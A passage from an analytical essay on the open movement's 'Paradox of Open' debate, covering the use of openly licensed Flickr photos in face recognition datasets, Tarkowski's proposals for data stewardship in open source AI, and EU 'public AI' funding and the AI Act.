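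Boyle (2023) replied four days later in *Straw Men and Weak Reeds*, mostly to defend the movement's history. Zygmuntowski had suggested that some open activists ignored commons theory because it didn't suit them. Boyle has the better evidence on this point. He points out that he had persuaded a reluctant Ostrom to apply her work to information, and that she wrote on the subject for a conference he organised in 2001.

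His practical objection matters more for the essay. When Boyle and his colleagues were developing the Creative Commons licences, people asked for versions limited to education, to the global poor or to users under 18, and for one that ruled out machine learning. Each would have raised hard questions, such as whether a licence for education covers for-profit schools or training inside a company, or what happens when a user turns 18. Someone who wanted to combine two openly shared works might also have found that their licence conditions clashed.

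Keller and Tarkowski published their reply on the same day, 23 January 2023. In Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) they stood by the paradox but retreated on copyright, agreeing with Slater that campaigners should widen their focus rather than switch it. "We need to design the gatekeepers of open," they wrote, "even if that sounds like another paradox." They proposed working in layers, with ordinary openness remaining the rule for much public, non-personal data and for publicly funded media, and a community or institution controlling access where openness wasn't enough.

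Working in layers answers part of Boyle's practical objection. Most material could keep its simple standard licence, and an institution could decide hard cases one at a time, which a licence's wording can't do. But somebody still has to decide which resources need a gatekeeper, and the authors give examples without a general test. They also don't address Boyle's comparative question. In their own example, openly licensed photographs are used to train face recognition systems, which harms the people in the pictures. This harm is a stronger argument for limits than the claim that big companies gain the most, because it would exist even if small companies gained just as much.

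Open Future had hoped to unite the movement around a shared policy agenda. In its report for 2022, it admitted that it had not fully met this goal, largely because the movement had fewer places for strategic discussion than Open Future had assumed. It decided to pursue specific campaigns instead.

Researchers have since taken up the idea, including Katja Mayer, a sociologist at the University of Vienna. *Paradoxes of Openness* (Mayer, 2026), her book chapter on the systems that support open research, applies it to open access publishing, research data and benchmarking. She argues that open resources flow mainly to those who can exploit them at scale, while the institutions that maintain them bear the cost of upkeep. Her complaint is more practical than the original essay's, since a university library can add up what its servers and staff cost. The responses she discusses include different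 terms of access for different users and ways of making those who profit pay something back.

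## Tarkowski's proposals on the digital commons and AI

### Building as well as regulating

In "The Paradox of Open", Keller and Tarkowski called for public alternatives to the big platforms without explaining how to build them or attract users. They said more in "Regulate, but build too", a December 2021 essay in the online magazine Social Europe. The EU was then preparing laws to restrain the largest platforms. Keller and Tarkowski thought such laws were necessary, but they also thought people who leave a platform need somewhere to go.

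EU law already gave people the right to take their personal data with them, but it was of limited use. Facebook, for example, let users download their posts and photographs but not their contact lists or comments. Tarkowski and Keller therefore backed a stronger rule, interoperability, which would require platforms to let other services use their data.

They also wanted Europe to build social networks and sharing-economy platforms under democratic control, along with public infrastructure for education, culture and health. Public bodies, companies and civic groups would each run some of the services, which would vary in size and exchange data. Work would begin in fields that commercial platforms did not yet control, such as education and health. Public investment would fund it, but they gave no sum and named no institution to lead it.

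Starting where the platforms are weak makes sense. A hospital can join a shared system for medical data without persuading its patients to leave Facebook. Social networks are harder, because people stay where their friends are. Open Future's later policy brief, *Fostering Plurality, Integrity and Safety in Digital Public Spaces*, lists network effects and the incumbents' head start among the obstacles facing open social networks. Open Future's answer is lasting public funding, which it is advocating ahead of the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Funding would keep the servers running, but it wouldn't bring anyone's friends across. Interoperability could do more, because it might let someone on a small network reach friends on a large one. Regulation may therefore have to take effect before efforts to build open social networks can succeed.

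### The photographs that trained face recognition

Tarkowski's work on AI began with a case that had troubled the open movement since 2019. He wrote in *Launch of the AI_Commons white paper* (2022) that Open Future chose the case as a starting point for the broader argument of "The Paradox of Open".

Suppose a photographer posts wedding pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr under a Creative Commons licence. The photographer owns the copyright, so the licence can let strangers copy the pictures. But the guests have privacy rights, which the photographer can't sign away.

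In 2014 researchers from Yahoo Labs, Snapchat, a US national laboratory and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, published YFCC100M, a list of links to about 100 million openly licensed Flickr photos and videos. The list covered every kind of subject, but other researchers then picked out the faces. The researcher Adam Harvey traced what followed. The figures below come from Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) and *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (2022), a study that Open Future commissioned.

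| Dataset | Year | Size | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC100M | 2014 | 99.2 million photos, 800,000 videos | Flickr |
| MegaFace | 2016 | 3,311,471 photos, 4,753,320 faces | YFCC100M |
| IBM Diversity in Faces | 2019 | 1,070,000 images | YFCC100M |
| FairFace | 2019 | 108,501 images | YFCC100M |
| DiveFace | 2019 | 139,677 images | MegaFace |

Researchers at the University of Washington made MegaFace, which covers 672,057 people from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users. It became a standard test for companies selling face recognition. Harvey found download requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the head of Clearview AI, among thousands of others.

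It is less clear whether anyone broke the licences. Harvey calculated that the licences on 69 per cent of the MegaFace photos banned commercial use and that all of the photos required credit, which the dataset didn't give. But a licence's conditions apply only if the user needs the licence. American law permits some copying as "fair use", and EU law has exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections). Creative Commons pointed to fair use in March 2019, in *Use and Fair Use*, after NBC News reported on IBM's dataset. It added that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

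Harvey thinks obeying the licence could even make matters worse, because giving credit attaches real names to face data that European and some American laws protect. This is a problem for self-portraits, but in most other pictures the credit names the photographer rather than the person shown.

Tarkowski and Zuzanna Warso, Open Future's Director of Research, brought this research together in *AI_Commons* (2023). They concluded that there was a "governance vacuum" because nobody, from the photographer to the company using the finished software, had taken responsibility for the people in the pictures. Flickr and Creative Commons dealt with copyright. Dataset makers assumed that photographers had asked their subjects' permission, which Tarkowski and Warso call a frequent legal fiction. No system existed for passing on a record of consent. University ethics committees often lacked the expertise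 to judge such projects and tended to consider harm to participants more than harm to society.

They also drew on the firm Selkie Study's survey of people who share photos openly, which appears in Open Future's *Use of openly licensed photographs and machine learning* (2022). Respondents were unsure who should be responsible for the use of photographed faces. Asking the people in the photos would have been at least as useful.

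Tarkowski and Warso are inconsistent about whether the licences were breached. They write that the case seemed to involve no breach of the conditions, but later report Harvey's evidence of missing credits and ignored limits on commercial use. Their main conclusion still holds, because even full compliance with the licences would not have secured the consent of the people photographed, such as wedding guests.

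They proposed treating copyright licences as a minimum and adding rules on who may use a dataset and for what. They discussed letting people opt out, tracing how others reuse a picture, and licences that forbid harmful uses. They also thought that building new, well-run datasets mattered more than policing old ones. The case of MegaFace supports this view, because its copies and derivatives were hard to recall after its makers withdrew it. Harvey also saw other withdrawn datasets reappear on file-sharing networks. Boyle, who had attacked "The Paradox of Open", had also called for "ethical open datasets", so the two sides were closer on this than their quarrel over gatekeepers suggests.

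### Access between open and closed

Developers of language models and image generators soon moved from using openly licensed collections to copying much of the public web. In response, *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) proposed six principles for managing training datasets as a commons, so that companies could not capture the value of what others had shared.

Tarkowski developed the idea with the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. Open Future and the Initiative held a workshop in Paris in October 2024, while the Initiative was finishing a definition of open source AI that requires developers to describe their training data but not to share it. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) resulted from this collaboration. Tarkowski is the only named author, but 17 people, including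 Keller, helped design it, so it is partly a group position.

Tarkowski distinguishes four types of data:

- Open data, which anyone may use and share, such as the maps of OpenStreetMap.
- Public data, which anyone can see without permission, such as the web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl collects.
- Obtainable data, which people can get through a deal, a subscription or a request.
- Unshareable data, which privacy law, contracts or property rights keep confidential.

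The workshop concentrated on open and public data, but his proposals for access apply to all four. Full openness remains the best outcome where it is possible. Where it isn't, a data holder could attach conditions, such as requiring anyone who improves a dataset to give the improved version back. A trust or cooperative could hold data on its members' behalf, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with health records. A community could set its own terms, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has done with a licence for its material. Website owners could signal that they don't want AI developers to train on their pages.

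Many of these decisions would involve data stewards, institutions that prepare and maintain a dataset and mediate between the people who supply the data and those who want to use it. Libraries, archives and research bodies already do this for their own collections. Tarkowski wants the communities that produce data to have a say as well as individual rights holders, but he gives no one the final say. His four types classify data by how easy it is to get now, so a steward still has to decide how easy it should be.

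Tarkowski himself raises the most serious objection, that conditions on access undo openness. He warns that each new mechanism could shrink the commons by replacing general permission with individual permissions, and that only "a fine line" separates gated sharing from private ownership. If many people opt out, the remaining data may give a distorted picture of the world. He adds that communities that restrict their data to keep out free riders could leave everyone, including themselves, with less open source AI.

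He replies that conditions make it possible to share more kinds of data. Like Zygmuntowski's case for gatekeepers, this argument is stronger for health records than for material that is already open. A new condition on open material can only restrict its use, unless the owner was about to withdraw it. Tarkowski has some evidence that owners are withdrawing material, in a study by the research group Data Provenance Initiative that found a marked rise in websites telling AI crawlers to stay out. The study shows that owners object to the present arrangement, but they might not let the crawlers back in under a better one.

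Other critics object to the Open Source Initiative's definition because it makes sharing the training data optional. They argue that outsiders can't check or reproduce a model without its data, and that a company can call its product open while withholding the most important part. Supporters of the definition answer that privacy law, consent and the wishes of communities rule out publishing some datasets. A steward could partly reconcile the two positions by letting auditors examine a confidential dataset without releasing it to everyone, although that wouldn't satisfy people who want to rebuild the model themselves.

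The practical difficulties may be greater than the philosophical ones. Tarkowski concedes that few data trusts or cooperatives have worked in practice and that even fewer have grown large. Open licences spread because they were simple and standard, and he wants the newer tools to be simple and standard too. Creative Commons is developing one, a set of signals for AI use, and has asked for collections to test it. Tarkowski also doubts that "share alike" conditions survive training, since a model stores numbers rather than the works themselves. As alternatives he mentions taxes, levies and paid compulsory licences, with exceptions for research and nonprofits. A levy would avoid much of the gatekeeping problem because it could charge those who profit from the data while leaving it open to everyone.

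### Public AI

A small developer with good data still needs computers to train a model. In 2025 Tarkowski extended his argument from data to everything an AI system depends on, using the term "public AI". The white paper *Public AI* by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) defines public AI as AI with transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to components such as data and models, and a clear public purpose. Felix Sieker works at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that commissioned the paper.

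They grade projects by how public they are, on a scale of six levels. The lowest level is for commercial software that anyone may use, such as PyTorch, a programming library that Meta released. Alia, a Spanish project that uses public data, models and computers, is at the top. OLMo, a fully open model from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is on the fifth level because it relied on commercial computers. It still ranks above the EU's own supercomputing centres, so the grade does not depend on state ownership alone.

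Tarkowski and Sieker applied the idea to EU policy in a brief they launched at the European Parliament on 13 January 2026 (*Public AI and Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) reduce the definition to three requirements: equal access, public goals and public control. They say the EU is right to invest but risks paying for private products that leave it as dependent as before.

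By late 2025, the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that smaller companies and researchers can use. It also plans up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The plan assumes that one or two large laboratories would keep a gigafactory busy, but Tarkowski and Sieker point out that Europe has only one candidate, the French company Mistral. They propose opening the gigafactories to many clients, including public bodies, and using them to store open datasets and models and to run AI systems as well as train them.

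They want the EU to fund a family of permanently open source AI models under democratic governance. The main models should be "at or near the frontier" of capability, with smaller ones for particular languages and sciences. The white paper had reserved the term "open source" for models whose training data is also free to use. The 2026 brief is more lenient and asks for open datasets "wherever possible", with full documentation of the rest. That fits Tarkowski's view that access to some data should stay restricted, but it leaves outsiders without part of what they need to reproduce a model.

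On data, Tarkowski and Sieker propose turning the EU's planned "data labs" into stewards of a European data commons, with a gatekeeping role and different rules for different datasets. They also want the Commission to confirm that the EU's existing copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover AI training on lawfully accessible material. Tarkowski had already spent years campaigning for broad exceptions for schools. But this clarification could help large commercial developers as well as public ones, which is in tension with his worry that AI companies exploit the commons. The problem comes from the exception that is open to anyone unless the rights holder opts out, since the only other one is for research organisations.

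The brief doesn't estimate what its proposals would cost. Its figures cover money the EU has already promised or spent, and much of the argument is about redirecting that money. The EU's InvestAI programme is meant to combine €50 billion of public money with €150 billion from private investors. A €20 billion fund within it would pay about a third of the cost of building the gigafactories, which implies a total of roughly €60 billion. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models in many languages, received nearly €40 million. The gigafactory fund is 500 times as large, which supports the brief's criticism that Europe spends on computers without deciding what to build with them.

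The gigafactory funding is not all in place. A regulation that took effect in January 2026 allows up to €4.12 billion from EU programmes, according to *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?*, an Open Future analysis. When Open Future wrote the analysis, the formal call for proposals had not yet opened and businesses were divided on the plan.

### Can a public project keep up?

The obvious objection to these proposals is that public bodies can't keep pace with private laboratories. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), writing for Euronews, count 40 foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. Tarkowski and Sieker count only models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. By June 2025 there were 33, of which two were European, both made by Mistral. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United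 States and $19 billion in the EU.

They concede that matching the strongest commercial models "may not be feasible – or even desirable", but argue that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, and K2-Think as examples of what developers can do with limited resources, using methods such as distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. They add that many public services don't need the most powerful model, and that Europe could share the cost with countries such as Britain, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India.

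The reply is strongest on public services, because a town hall can translate forms with a model much less capable than the best. Distillation is a weaker argument, because a model that learns by imitation needs a stronger one to imitate. If the strongest models belong to private companies, a public project that relies on distillation still depends on those companies.

The case for a public model also depends on how fast AI advances. Tarkowski and Sieker treat AI as a "normal technology" that changes society gradually. If they are right, a public model that is a year behind private ones is a reasonable purchase. But if models improve greatly in a year, hospitals and ministries will want the private ones, and the public model could lose the users who justify its cost.

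A further objection concerns the supply of chips. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that the largest buyers have already signed long contracts for the best computing capacity, so European buyers must accept whatever prices they are offered. It adds that a strict rule excluding foreign providers would mostly hurt European users. Tarkowski and Sieker don't propose such a rule. They reject full self-sufficiency and would accept foreign components in centres that European companies run on European soil. But the EU would still have to buy processors for its gigafactories in the market ICLE describes. Smaller models would reduce this problem because they need fewer chips, which is a good reason to fund them first.

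### The EU AI Act

Tarkowski and Sieker mention the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, only in passing, saying that it creates favourable conditions for open source AI. They criticise the Commission for overlooking the value of such systems in its investment plan. In the data paper he wrote alone, Tarkowski reports that workshop participants supported stronger general duties to disclose training data, on the grounds that developers who must reveal their sources have more reason to use open ones. Keller's work on a technical standard for opting out of AI training doesn't show what Tarkowski thinks of the Act's copyright rules.

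The favourable conditions include an exemption in the Act as adopted in 2024, which lets developers of open source general-purpose models skip some of the documentation that others must prepare. They must still publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy. The exemption gives companies an incentive to apply the word "open" too loosely, a practice critics call open-washing. Tarkowski and Sieker want the EU to fund models that meet a fairly demanding standard. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share them, and the code and trained parameters must be available to all.

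But the exemption may not help their main proposal. It does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 calculations, the same threshold they use to count the world's leading models. A European public model near the frontier would probably cross it and face the full set of duties. The exemption would instead benefit the smaller, specialised models.
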